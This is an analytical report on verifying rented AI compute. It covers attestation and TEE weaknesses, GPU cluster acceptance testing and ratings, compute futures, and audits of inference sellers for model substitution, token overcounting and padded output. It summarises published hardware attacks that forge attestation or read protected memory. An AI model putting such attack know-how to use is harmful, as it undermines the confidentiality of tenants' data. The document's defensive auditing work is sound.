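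Sardar and colleagues argue from the severity scores that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is not very informative, because TEE.fail and WireTap have no scores, since the chip makers ruled them out of scope. MITRE's annex does support the existence of the flaw. It acknowledges relay weaknesses in some of these methods and points to a disclosure requirement in the main framework.

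One affected proposal at the IETF, the internet's main technical standards body, was withdrawn by its authors in July. SC Media reports that the responsible working group is adding formal verification to its process. In September, two other proposals still placed evidence in the handshake, and Sardar and colleagues say both remain vulnerable. They recommend collecting the evidence after the handshake, when the final keys exist and the machine can include something derived from them. They believe this would provide the strongest guarantee, and it requires only new software.

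### Changes after start-up

Evidence collected at start-up is useful later only if the machine has not changed since. Battering RAM was designed to exploit this with a device that behaves normally while the server starts and passes the checks. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that the device then turns malicious "with just a flip of a switch".

Checking attestation more often would not necessarily help. In one DDRop demonstration, the researchers copied a victim's memory and then restored what they had altered, leaving the victim's attestation status unchanged. MITRE's annex states that its framework relies only on what the TEE reports and cannot detect forged measurements if someone has compromised the underlying hardware.

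Ordinary software attacks are easier still, since the attacker only has to find a bug in the tenant's program. The TEE keeps protecting the compromised program from the server's owner while the program sends out the tenant's secrets. MITRE's proposed runtime checks might catch this, but they would miss an attack that changes only data, such as one that edits a setting to make an ordinary user an administrator. An attacker who steals a login credential from the machine can use it until it expires or someone revokes it. Short-lived credentials reduce the damage, but MITRE has not yet tested its listed defences on a working system.

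### Closed firmware and the vendor's keys

The last assumption is that the chip maker's code is sound and its secrets are safe. Outsiders can check very little of this for NVIDIA's GPUs. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) found that the driver's kernel module was the only open-source part of the H100's confidential computing system.

Only access controls protect the H100's unencrypted memory. NVIDIA excludes attackers who open the chip package and probe inside from its threat model because it considers this highly impractical. That seems reasonable for now, since the memory is inside the package and an interposer like those above would not fit. But NVIDIA may be overestimating the difficulty, since attacking the memory bus was also thought to be expensive, at an estimated $170,000, until someone found a cheaper way.

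*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the security firm CENSUS, describes a test of Intel TDX and H100s on an early version of Google's service. The main hardware attestation steps worked as expected, but CENSUS could not independently verify the firmware that the rest depended on. It also objected that the signing process concentrates trust in the vendors, and it advised customers to check the measurements as well as the verifier's result.

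If a chip's root of trust fails, an attacker may be able to forge its attestation reports, as recent work on AMD's chips shows. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret seed behind the attestation keys of EPYC Milan, an older server processor. AMD's chips derive these keys from the seed and the firmware version, so someone who has the seed could sign a report listing newer firmware than the machine is running. *Mior* (2026) presents another software-only attack on SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for protecting virtual machines. The attack lets whoever controls the host software read and change a protected machine's memory or forge valid reports.

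A provider's own administrators have that kind of control, and neither attack requires them to open a server. AMD cannot dismiss such attacks as physical. Three earlier attacks in the same series as Mior do have CVE numbers, with medium severity scores. Such a flaw affects every provider that uses the same chips, so losses could occur at the same time, which is a problem for insurers.

### What a seller could warrant

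A seller of hardware attestation should not promise that nobody can read the tenant's data, since Intel and AMD decline to promise that about their own chips. It could reasonably warrant narrower things that are within its control:

- At a stated time, a key that the manufacturer had certified, and was not listing as revoked, signed the evidence.
- The measurements matched a named set of reference values, under a policy that the customer can read.
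- The service tied the evidence to the keys that encrypt the customer's data.
- The service repeats the check at a stated interval and stops releasing keys after a failure.
- When researchers disclose a flaw, the seller tells customers and updates its policy within a set number of days.

None of this covers a provider that tampers with its own server, so someone has to establish where the machine is and who has physical access to it, which hardware attestation does not show. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines. According to the Ritual essay, anyone could run that firmware on a TDX server in a basement and produce evidence that looks the same as Google's. Chuang and colleagues recommend that customers verify the location or accept only specific processors known to be in secure buildings.

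Intel is working on part of this problem. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. A verifier can match the statement to the identity in the machine's evidence, which would expose a report signed with a key from somebody else's server. However, the statement is signed by the owner or another party, not Intel, and it lasts five years by default, so the machine could easily change hands before it expires. The statement also doesn't cover how well the owner guards the machine, and it doesn't help if the owner is the attacker.

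An independent inspector could fill that gap. Proof of Cloud, an alliance of companies that use TEEs, already has human witnesses confirm that specific processors are under a specific provider's control. According to the Ritual essay, this is too slow to scale because someone has to verify each processor. In a large GPU cloud, an inspector would probably need to check a sample of servers against an inventory.

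An annual visit would not be enough, because an attacker can install an interposer in minutes and could remove it before the inspector arrives. A useful certificate of custody would have to cover the whole period between visits: who entered the room, who opened which server, whether a second person was present, and where each memory module had been since it left the factory. People who audit buildings and procedures would have to establish these facts, so a tenant who bought hardware attestation to avoid trusting the provider still has to trust the auditors' findings.

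## Testing whether rented GPU clusters perform as sold

Hardware attestation can show that a machine contains genuine GPUs, but not how much work a tenant will get out of them. Two clusters with the same chips and hourly price can produce quite different amounts of work, for reasons that seldom appear on the price list.

### Why a GPU-hour is not a standard good

The chip model is the easiest difference to see. In *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, Mills (2026) reports that the rental firm Massed Compute listed hourly prices in October 2026 from $0.97 for an L40S to $3.62 for an H200, with the H100 at $2.73.

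The network is harder to judge. A large training job splits a model across hundreds of GPUs that exchange results at every step, so one slow link can hold up all of them. NVIDIA reports that its partners' clusters routinely train 8% to 12% slower than its own reference design on identical hardware, usually because several small configuration mistakes add up. One partner's job ran 31% slow on 512 GPUs even though each server looked healthy by itself, and the main fix was changing one network setting.

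Sharing a machine can also slow training. On another partner's cluster, the software that managed the virtual machines ran on the same processor cores that fed data to the GPUs, and training stalled for 50 to 100 milliseconds at a time. Nanos and colleagues also timed downloads for ClusterMAX 2.0. A 22-gigabyte software package took less than 10 seconds to download at CoreWeave and more than four minutes at many of the lower-rated providers.

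Failures often start outside the GPU. SemiAnalysis counted seven interruptions in two months at TensorWave, a neocloud that rents out AMD chips. The causes included server firmware, storage maintenance and a power cut, and none was directly related to the GPUs. How long a provider takes to notice and repair a fault can matter as much as how often faults occur.

### Goodput, and when the cheaper cluster costs more

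Goodput is the useful work that a tenant gets for each hour paid for. Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026), in *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*, give formulas for how failures reduce it. Most small and medium-sized training clusters save a copy of the work, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals. When one server fails, every GPU in the job stops and later resumes from the last checkpoint. If no spare server is ready, each failure costs:

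GPU-hours lost = (time to notice + half the checkpoint interval + time to replace the server + time to restart) × GPUs in the job

The formula uses half the interval because a failure comes, on average, midway between two checkpoints.

Suppose a tenant runs one job on 1,000 GPUs for 30 days and saves a checkpoint every hour. The prices below are invented, but the failure rates and times are those Nanos and colleagues assume for a well-run neocloud (A) and a weaker one (B).

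| | Cluster A | Cluster B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per GPU-hour | $3.00 | $2.70 |
| GPU-hours between failures | 25,000 | 15,000 |
| Failures in the month | 28.8 | 48 |
| Time to notice a failure | 15 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Work lost since the last checkpoint | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Time to replace the server | 15 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Time to restart the job | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
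| Time lost in the month, out of 720 hours | 33.6 hours | 132 hours |
| Useful share of the time | 95.3% | 81.7% |
| Cost per useful GPU-hour | $3.15 | $3.31 |

Cluster B is 10% cheaper to rent but costs 5% more per hour of useful work. It would be the better buy only if it rented for less than $2.57.

The result depends heavily on job size. If the same tenant ran 125 separate jobs on eight GPUs each, a failure would stop only eight GPUs. Cluster B would then lose about 0.15% of its time and would clearly be the better buy. Nanos and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about inference, where the weaker neocloud's extra failures and downtime affect only about 0.5% of the total cost, even if each repair takes eight hours. Inference sellers can therefore make good use of cheap capacity that would be a poor choice for a large training run.

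For a training job on 4,096 GPUs, the researchers estimated the loss at about 6% for a top-rated neocloud, 11% for a general cloud company and 21% for a weaker neocloud. Some of that gap comes from the tenant's software, because they assumed a different recovery method for each provider and only the weaker neocloud's tenant had to go back to a checkpoint. The failure rates are also assumptions, based on tests and interviews, and in April 2026 the researchers were still asking tenants to share real failure records.

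### An acceptance test in order

A tenant can measure some of this before committing by making the contract depend on an acceptance test at handover. Several providers publish the checks they run, and a tenant could ask for the same ones.

The test starts with an inventory to confirm that the servers contain the hardware in the contract. AWS's *Deep health checks* include a count of the GPUs and the links between them. AMD's *Closing the GPU Cluster Validation Gap* describes a six-phase procedure that also counts the network cards and checks their firmware. Hardware attestation helps here because a signed report is much harder to fake than the model name an operating system displays.

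The next step is a burn-in, which runs the chips hard so that weak parts fail before the tenant depends on them. AWS's GPU diagnostics typically take 45 to 90 minutes. Crusoe, a GPU cloud, runs basic checks, then performance benchmarks, then sustained stress tests. It repeats some tests after each upgrade because a bad update can cause faults in a healthy server. In racks of 72 GPUs, a burn-in also heats the chips and connections together, so they expand and contract as they would in use.

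The usual network benchmark is all-reduce, in which the system adds up numbers from every GPU and sends the total back to each one. The tester compares the speed with what the hardware should achieve. Crusoe's *Burn-in validation* requires its AMD servers to pass this test together before the company considers them ready for distributed training. Google Cloud's *Test clusters* describes a search that tenants can run for stragglers, servers slow enough to delay the rest. For storage, a tenant can time how long a model takes to load into GPU memory, since slow storage delays every restart. The median in the ClusterMAX 2.0 tests was about 12 seconds for a model with 15 billion weights.

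Training can be slow even on a cluster that does well on benchmarks. On one cluster that NVIDIA investigated, the network reached the expected speed in tests that engineers ran directly on the server, but training was 13% to 53% too slow. The training job ran inside a container (a package that holds a program and the files it needs) that lacked a file describing the network's layout, and the software gave no error message. NVIDIA therefore advises running the checks inside the same container as the real work. A short training job across many servers is a sensible last benchmark, and Crusoe runs such jobs before it hands over a cluster.

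In the final step, the tester makes a GPU or server appear faulty and times how long the provider takes to notice the fault and to replace the hardware. These are two of the figures that separate clusters A and B. On AWS, Nanos and colleagues saw the system identify simulated faults in under two minutes and replace the servers in under 20. At Ori, a neocloud with sites in London and Dallas, a simulated fault produced no alert and no replacement in 18 hours. The test is quick because nobody has to wait for a real breakdown, but it may miss the most common problem in large training clusters, a server that keeps working but slowly gets worse.

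For that reason, testing has to continue after handover. The neocloud Verda repeats its benchmarks every six hours, and its dashboard marks a check as overdue if no result arrives. But thorough tests need idle GPUs. CoreWeave cannot run its full verification on a server while a long job occupies the GPUs, and Together AI warns that its tests affect running work. The busiest servers therefore get the fewest thorough tests, although providers can monitor their temperatures and error logs. SemiAnalysis advises tenants to keep logs and screenshots of any downtime, because it has seen only gold and platinum providers offer credits without being asked.

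### What a provider can game

A provider that knows which machines a customer will test can replace their weak parts and assign its best engineers to them. SemiAnalysis saw something like this in 2025. It sent its criteria to providers on August 6, and Nanos and colleagues believe that many then delayed handing over their clusters to prepare. Some installed Slurm, a widely used job scheduler, for the first time about a week before the handover. Others rushed to fix security flaws they had just learned about. The researchers penalised long delays and asked customers which features they could actually use.

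The software company vCluster now publishes a guide to earning a Gold rating with its products. The guide estimates how long each step takes and lists the criteria that the step should improve. Some preparation for the rating helps all of a provider's tenants, since a provider that fixes a security flaw usually fixes it for all of them. But tenants need to know how a provider usually performs, and a cluster that engineers have prepared by hand shows the best it can do.

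Short tests also favour unreliable providers. A five-day test like those for ClusterMAX 2.0 would take 3,840 GPU-hours on 32 GPUs. At the failure rates in the table, a tester would have an 86% chance of seeing no failures on cluster A and a 77% chance on cluster B, so they would learn very little about which is more reliable. A tenant would be more likely to see failures if they tested every server and repeated the tests without warning. Penalties for downtime would cover some of what the tests miss.

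### ClusterMAX as a rating method

Most tenants cannot test dozens of providers, so they may start from a published rating. SemiAnalysis' *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works* describes how the firm runs real workloads on a provider's machines, reviews the provider's documents (including security certificates and service commitments), and collects feedback from the provider's customers. The ten criteria are security, lifecycle (how easily a customer can join, expand and leave), orchestration (the software that schedules jobs), storage, networking, reliability, monitoring, pricing, partnerships and availability.

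The new version, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), came out on September 23, 2026. It tracks far more providers than before but awards half as many medals.

| | Version 2.0 (November 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Providers rated | 84 | 77 |
| Providers tracked | 209 | 323 |
| Customers interviewed | Over 140 | Over 200 |
| Providers with a medal (Bronze or higher) | 37 | 19 |
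| Platinum | CoreWeave | CoreWeave, Nebius |
| Gold | Nebius, Oracle, Azure, Crusoe, Fluidstack | Oracle, Google Cloud |

The tier below Bronze is now a "Participation Ribbon", given to 15 providers that, in the researchers' opinion, do the bare minimum. Underperforming comes next, and services that SemiAnalysis could not test have a separate category. The rating covers clusters that the provider manages for the tenant, but not data center buildings or inference sellers. The researchers also probed security, and their early findings prompted the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever to warn publicly that neoclouds have limited cybersecurity.

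The customer interviews partly make up for the weakness of short tests, because a customer who has used a cluster for a year knows how often it breaks. CoreWeave's higher prices also give the ratings some support. SemiAnalysis puts the difference at roughly 10% to 15% per GPU-hour in several cases. In the worked example, cluster A could charge up to 17% more than B before a tenant with one large job would be better off switching.

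The tiers are less useful to someone signing a long contract. Crusoe's rating went from Gold in April 2026 to Bronze in September. Its service may not have become worse, since the grades are relative and SemiAnalysis raised its standards for version 3.0. But a tenant who signed a three-year contract in April because of the Gold rating now rents from a Bronze provider.

*The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) states that SemiAnalysis's pay from clients does not depend on the ratings. The partnerships criterion raises another concern about independence because, in version 2.0, it included investment by NVIDIA or AMD and performance certification by NVIDIA, which makes a chip maker's opinion of its own customers part of the rating.

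### NVIDIA's approval of its own customers

NVIDIA introduced that certification, called Exemplar Cloud, for providers in its Cloud Partner programme, with open benchmark recipes for training, fine-tuning and inference. To qualify, a cluster has to reach 95% of the speed of NVIDIA's reference design. The neocloud Nscale ran all the recipes itself, using 512 GPUs (about seven racks) for each workload.

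This threshold is fixed, unlike ClusterMAX's tiers. The recipes are open, so anyone with a suitable cluster can repeat the tests, which is probably a tenant's best protection against a lenient assessor.

NVIDIA has reasons to be lenient. It says the programme should give users consistent performance, but it also expects the programme to "drive consumption" and strengthen its relationships with cloud providers. A slow cluster makes NVIDIA's chips look bad, so the company has good reason to find faults and help partners fix them. It has much less reason to reject a provider that buys thousands of GPUs a year. A comparison with NVIDIA's own reference design also wouldn't show a tenant whether another company's chips offered better value.

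NVIDIA's engineers also help partners tune their clusters to reach the threshold. Exemplar status therefore shows that a provider reached 95% on one cluster, perhaps with NVIDIA's help. A tenant who rents a different cluster from the same provider should run the recipes again.

### Fake GPUs on open marketplaces

All these tests assume that the GPUs exist. In April 2024, people registered large numbers of nonexistent GPUs on io.net, a marketplace that connects owners of spare chips with customers, to collect rewards it offered suppliers. io.net responded by requiring machines to complete computing tasks that would be difficult without the advertised chip.

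The fraud was possible because the marketplace relied on what each machine reported about itself and rewarded owners for keeping machines connected, whether or not a customer used the chips. Hardware attestation can now stop the simplest version of this fraud on chips that support it, and a verifier that keeps a list of GPU identities can detect when someone registers the same chip twice.

Quality still varies between marketplaces. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews*, which cover version 2.0, put Vast.ai in the Bronze tier and both Akash Network and Aethir in the Underperforming tier.

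### Futures contracts and the standard GPU-hour

Traders want a GPU-hour that is the same everywhere so they can bet on its price or hedge against changes. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) set out the terms of two futures contracts, one for the H100 and one for the newer B200, which the exchange planned to list on October 5, 2026, subject to regulatory review. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for an average month. The price comes from indexes published by Silicon Data, which is backed by the trading firm DRW (CME Group, 2026). GARP's *Can't Get Enough Compute* (2026) reports that rival exchange operator Intercontinental Exchange plans similar futures based on an index from Ornn.

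CME's contracts settle in cash, so nobody has to prove that they delivered any computing. A tenant who buys an H100 contract at $2.50 an hour that settles at $3.00 receives 50 cents for each of the 730 hours, or $365, which helps pay the higher rent. The payment is the same whether the tenant's cluster ran perfectly or was down for half the month.

A draft of CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026) defines a GPU-hour as one hour of a single H100 SXM (the version of the chip for large servers), rented on demand and priced in US dollars. The index would collect list prices every hour from neoclouds and marketplaces, leaving out the largest general cloud companies. If a provider rents GPUs only in groups, the index would divide the price by the number of GPUs. Marketplace listings would count only if the marketplace's operator has verified the machine, so the index would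 rely on the marketplace to detect fakes.

The draft sets no minimum for network speed, storage or repair time. It gives every eligible price quote the same weight, but caps each provider at about a quarter of the total. A quote from Nebius, which has a Platinum rating, would count as much as one from Massed Compute, which version 2.0 of ClusterMAX rated Underperforming. The draft also keeps any provider whose average price is within 60% of the median and has not changed too suddenly. If the median were $2.50, the index could include prices from $1.00 to $4.00 as if they were for the same product.

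CME Group published a comment that prices "can vary dramatically across providers, regions and contract structures". An average of these prices may be good enough for a lender or large tenant worried about the whole market. It would not be enough for a contract that required actual delivery, because 730 GPU-hours could mean one chip for a month or 730 chips for an hour, and only the second could run a large training job. Such a contract would have to specify the network, the repair times and the acceptance test, and name a tester both sides trust.

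## Checking which model was run and whether the token bill is right

Customers who buy tokens instead of GPU-hours cannot run a burn-in or time a repair, because they have no direct access to the machine. An inference seller can cheat them mainly by running a cheaper model than the one on the invoice or by billing for more tokens than the model produced.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives an example of model substitution in which a seller advertises Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion weights, but serves the version with 70 billion. The seller could also serve a quantised copy, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. Sending only one request in ten to the cheaper model would still save money, and 90% of the answers would be genuine. Some substitution isn't meant to deceive. For example, a busy seller may move requests to a version with spare capacity.

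Overcounting is easiest with reasoning models. A seller can overcount visible text by claiming to have split it into more tokens, as in the Tangier example, but *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that the claimed split becomes less plausible as the number of tokens grows. This limit doesn't apply to hidden reasoning, which often makes up most of the tokens on the bill, according to *CoIn* (2025).

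A seller can also pad the output by secretly instructing the model to write more. The token count is then accurate and the answer may well be right, but the customer pays for words they did not ask for.

### What audits of real sellers have found

The worst results come from shadow APIs, services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 in places where the developer does not offer it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found that 187 academic papers had used 17 of these services. They tested eight models at each of three services with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends set questions and compares the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. For example, the answers from one service's GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

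Two of the 11 mismatches pointed to a larger model than the customer had ordered, which no seller would serve to save money. The tool may have been wrong in those cases, but error alone is unlikely to explain all 11 mismatches. When Zhang and colleagues tried the tool on services whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged only 3% of those running the advertised model and missed 5% of those running a substitute. The tool also missed what may be the most serious problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three services but scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84% through Google's own service. The cause is unknown.

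Individuals who do not disclose their identity run 15 of the 17 services, so these results are weak evidence about established sellers. Better evidence comes from Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. Kimi is open-weight, so anyone can download the weights and sell access. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each seller 4,000 requests and checks tool calls, the structured messages a model uses to make another program do something. It measures how closely the seller's model matches Moonshot's own service in when it calls a tool, and how many of the calls have the correct format. The table shows some of the results for one version, Kimi K2 0905, on November 15, 2025.

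| Service | Agreement on when to call a tool | Calls in the correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | At least 80% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | At least 80% | 100% |
| vLLM (standard software) | At least 80% | 76.0% |
| SGLang (standard software) | At least 80% | 73.1% |
| Baseten | At least 80% | 72.5% |
| Together | At least 80% | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% |

Moonshot AI accepts any agreement score above 80%, because its own service averaged 84% over repeated runs and never fell below 82.7%. Ten of the 12 outside sellers passed. Nebius had the lowest score, and its model made about half as many tool calls as Moonshot's. SemiAnalysis later rated Nebius's GPU clusters Platinum, so a good cluster rating evidently does not guarantee good inference.

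None of these low scores proves fraud. vLLM and SGLang are free programs for running models, and both produced many badly formatted calls when Moonshot tested them unmodified. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes the first results of running Kimi K2 on vLLM as "broken". Four sellers had format scores of 72% to 73%, almost the same as SGLang's, so they may have used standard software with its bugs. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported to wrong decoding settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words. The customer gets a worse product whether the cause is fraud or error, but a refund claim may depend on the cause.

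Moonshot competes with the sellers it grades, and it has published half of the test requests. Its newer verifier, released with Kimi K2.6, has six checks. One is a long mathematics test meant to expose quantisation damage that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours. A large customer could afford that once a quarter, but probably not every day.

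Padding may be common too. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) flagged seven of the 15 commercial services they tested. They sent each question in two separate requests, one with an added instruction that lengthens the answer. An honest service's answer grows a great deal, while a padded answer grows much less because it is already long. On models the researchers had padded themselves, the test caught 85.1% of cases on average, with a false-alarm rate below 2%. At that rate, the test would wrongly flag fewer than one of 15 honest services on average.

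However, Chen and colleagues count any undisclosed change that lengthens answers, even one meant to improve them, so some of the seven services may just have a hidden instruction to be thorough. Services do have an incentive to pad, since in the researchers' experiments padding made answers more than ten times as long while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The researchers also cite an audit that found bills wrong by as much as 62.8% at commercial gateways, which pass requests on to other providers.

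### Comparing the outputs

Most of these audits examined only the responses to requests. An auditor can do this without the seller's help or knowledge, by sending requests like any other customer and comparing the responses with what the advertised model would produce.

The difficulty is that honest sellers' answers also differ, because sellers choose different decoding settings and add their own standing instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test designed to allow for this. The auditor runs its own copy of the advertised model over each returned answer and works out how probable the model finds each token. An improbable token is surprising. Each answer then gets a score:

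z = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

Here the expected surprise and standard deviation are those of text the model writes itself. The auditor then adjusts the copy's temperature, the main setting for randomness, until the scores for the whole batch centre on zero. This cancels most of the effect of an honest seller's settings, which shift every answer's score in much the same way. An answer from a different model should still stand out. The auditor counts the answers that score above 3 and flags the seller if there are more of these than honest configurations would normally produce.

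A test with 200 requests costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on one GPU. Across 26 services that appeared honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. When a seller replaced 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, with a median of 99%. It was less reliable for one very plausible substitute, the previous release of the same model as served on its developer's own platform. When requests used the default decoding settings, as an ordinary customer's would, the test never detected this substitute at a 10% share, and doubling the number of requests did not help. At a 25% share, the detection rate was only 7%. When the auditor fixed the settings and kept the answers short, the test detected this substitute at a 10% share 42% of the time with 200 requests and 71% with 400.

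Two older tests did worse in the same study. Model Equality Testing checks whether two sets of answers could come from the same model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each answer among many that a trusted copy gives to the same question. If the models match, the ranks should be evenly spread. According to *API-TAIL*, neither test detected 10% substitution in 200 requests when set to tolerate honest variation. TokenRhythm used its own adaptations of these tests, which may have put them at a disadvantage. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, where the dishonest services replaced every answer, Model Equality Testing missed 18.7% of those services and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the honest ones.

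If an honest seller had a 6.9% chance of failing each month, and the results were independent, it would have a 58% chance of failing at least once in a year. A failed output test is therefore a reason to investigate a seller but not to penalise it. *API-TAIL* also requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models such as GPT-5.

### Auditing reasoning that nobody can see

When the reasoning is hidden, the auditor has no text to compare. *CoIn* has the seller commit to its reasoning by handing over a hash of each block of it. The auditor then samples some blocks and checks whether they are relevant to the answer. PALACE estimates from the question and answer how much reasoning the model should have needed. When the reasoning is visible but the token count is in doubt, a third method looks for a pattern of overcounting across many bills.

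*Token Inflation* measured how much a dishonest seller could inflate the hidden token count without detection under each of the three auditing methods. Under *CoIn*, the average was 1,469%, which turns an honest $100 bill into one of about $1,569. Under PALACE, it was 247% when the seller also supplied the data used to train the auditor's estimator, and under the third method it was 51%.

The seller could try a false report against the auditor's test before submitting it. This is much harder if the auditor chooses the test only after the seller has committed to a report. In *CoIn*, the share of invented reasoning that passed fell from 73% to at most 28%. That is still too high for billing, and stronger methods have to examine the computation itself.

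### Re-running requests and committing in advance

The most direct check is for the auditor to take a sample of past requests, with their answers and settings, and rerun them on a trusted copy of the model. The auditor can feed in the seller's answer and check whether the model would have produced those tokens, without generating the answer again. Rerunning 1% of requests adds about 1% to the computing bill. Unlike a statistical test, this check can produce evidence about a particular request.

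The auditor needs the weights and any hidden reasoning, which sellers of closed models will not hand over. The results also never match exactly, because different chips round numbers differently, so the auditor has to allow some tolerance. The audit's error rate depends on how much tolerance is allowed.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that solves the first problem by doing the re-run on the seller's premises, inside a TEE that reveals only whether the check passed. The seller first publishes a hash of the model's weights. A model processes text in a series of layers, which AFTUNE divides into blocks. While answering a request, the seller records the numbers that pass from each block to the next and sends the customer hashes of them. Later, the customer picks a request and a block. The TEE loads that part of the model, checks the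 hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the results. The seller can't change its records after sending the hashes, and it sends them before it knows what the customer will pick.

AFTUNE slowed inference by 4% to 15% on two fairly small language models. Checking a request took 6 to 27 seconds, and the seller had to store 0.8 to 3.8 megabytes per request. A seller with a million requests a day would therefore accumulate roughly one to four terabytes daily until the audit period ended.

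If a cheat alters k blocks and the customer checks a share π of the blocks, the chance of detection is about 1 − (1 − π)^k. In an example from Jin and colleagues, 100 of 1,000 blocks are altered, and checking 1% of the blocks catches the cheat about 65% of the time. Replacing the whole model alters every block, so checking any one block is enough to detect it.

Rounding is a bigger problem when the tampering is subtle. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, two honest runs differed by about as much as an attacker would need to change to alter an answer. Jin and colleagues therefore want inference to use at least the 32-bit format, which makes the differences 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller. Their tests used bfloat16 by default, so a seller that switched to 32-bit would probably see a larger slowdown than 4% to 15%. AFTUNE also relies on a TEE in a server the seller owns, where the physical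 attacks described earlier work best.

### Cryptographic proofs and TEEs

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The seller runs the model and computes a short proof that the published weights produced this output from this input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, and the chance of a false proof passing is negligible.

Jin and colleagues put the overhead of recent proof systems at thousands of times the ordinary computation, and the time to prove a single token from a model with 13 billion weights at up to 15 minutes. At that rate, proving a 200-token answer would take about two days. Proofs are therefore practical only for a small sample of requests or a small part of the work, such as adding up the bill.

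Running the whole service inside a TEE has far less overhead, and it added little delay in the *OpenPcc* tests described earlier. If the evidence covers the weights and the token counter, every request gets the same protection, so the auditor doesn't need to sample. GPUs with a confidential mode have much more memory than the processor TEE on Jin and colleagues' server, which was limited to 16 gigabytes, so their objection that large models do not fit applies less to these GPUs. A more serious weakness is that someone who breaks the TEE can sign for any model and any token count.

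A seller could also put only the token counter inside the TEE. *Token Inflation* concludes that this would settle disputes about how the seller split visible text into tokens, but not about hidden reasoning. The seller could feed invented reasoning to the counter and get a valid receipt for it. To prevent that, the evidence has to link the count to the run that produced the tokens.

### Tokenprov, from accepted request to recomputed bill

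A bill can be wrong even if the tokens in every call are counted accurately. An AI agent may make dozens of model calls to complete one task, often through a broker that chooses a provider for each call. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents Tokenprov, a six-step protocol that traces the charges through this chain.

1. The customer signs an authorisation that lists the permitted models and providers, the pricing rules and a spending limit.
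2. The agent's control program gives each call a new identifier and passes it to the broker. The broker chooses a provider, fixes the version of the price list and passes the call on. Both sides sign a record at each handover and keep a copy. When the provider signs, it has accepted the call.
3. The provider runs the model and counts the tokens in five categories: newly processed input, input reused from a cache, additions to the cache, reasoning, and output.
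4. The provider signs a receipt with the call's identifier, the counts, the charge and a commitment to the result. It attaches evidence from a TEE, or commits to the data from which it can later produce a proof.
5. The broker and the control program sign the total and enter it in a ledger that nobody can alter afterwards. The ledger rejects a second bill for the same request.
6. An auditor picks requests at random, or a customer challenges a bill. The auditor matches every accepted call to exactly one receipt, checks the provider's evidence, applies the price list to the counts and adds any permitted fees. The bill passes only if this total equals both the amount in the ledger and the amount on the customer's bill.

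Matching each signed acceptance to exactly one receipt catches a fraud that checking each receipt separately would miss. Suppose an agent makes two calls, costing 2 cents and 5 cents. The broker lists the 5-cent receipt twice, leaves out the other and charges 10 cents instead of 7. Both entries carry a genuine signature and add up to the amount charged. But one identifier appears twice, and the provider's signed acceptance of the 2-cent call has no matching receipt.

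In tests with eight calls per request, Tokenprov added 54 to 66 milliseconds of work while each request ran, and the evidence took up about 140 kilobytes. Each call's proof took about 148 milliseconds to produce, but the provider can wait until an auditor asks for it. Postponing the proofs cut the protocol's delay per request from 1.2 seconds to under 9 milliseconds.

In the main security test, the auditor rejected all 1,600 false bills, even though they all had valid signatures. A simpler scheme that matched handovers to receipts without using the provider's evidence also rejected all 1,600, so most of the protection against dishonest brokers seems to come from the matching.

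The evidence about the model run is much less developed. The proofs that Du and colleagues timed cover the arithmetic of the charge, not the computation of the answer. In their TEE test, the isolated part only signed the receipts, while ordinary software counted the tokens. The design allows for a full proof or a fully protected run, but the low overheads above include neither.

The other limit is collusion that involves the agent's control program. When only the broker and provider colluded, the auditor caught them in all 500 trials, because the control program had kept a signed record that contradicted theirs. When the control program colluded with them, all the records agreed and the auditor accepted all 500 false bills. It also accepted all 500 when the control program and broker together hid what they had run. Customers should therefore run the control program themselves or get it from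 a company that doesn't profit from the bill. A customer who buys a complete agent from one seller has no independent record to compare. Tokenprov also does not try to judge whether the task needed every call, so even a correct bill may include unnecessary ones.

### How many checks are enough

Most of these methods are too expensive to apply to every request, so the auditor has to sample. Suppose the seller cheats on a share f of its requests, and a check on a cheated request catches it with probability d. A single random check then finds cheating with probability fd and misses it with probability 1 − fd. If the checks are independent, n of them detect the seller with probability

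P = 1 − (1 − fd)^n

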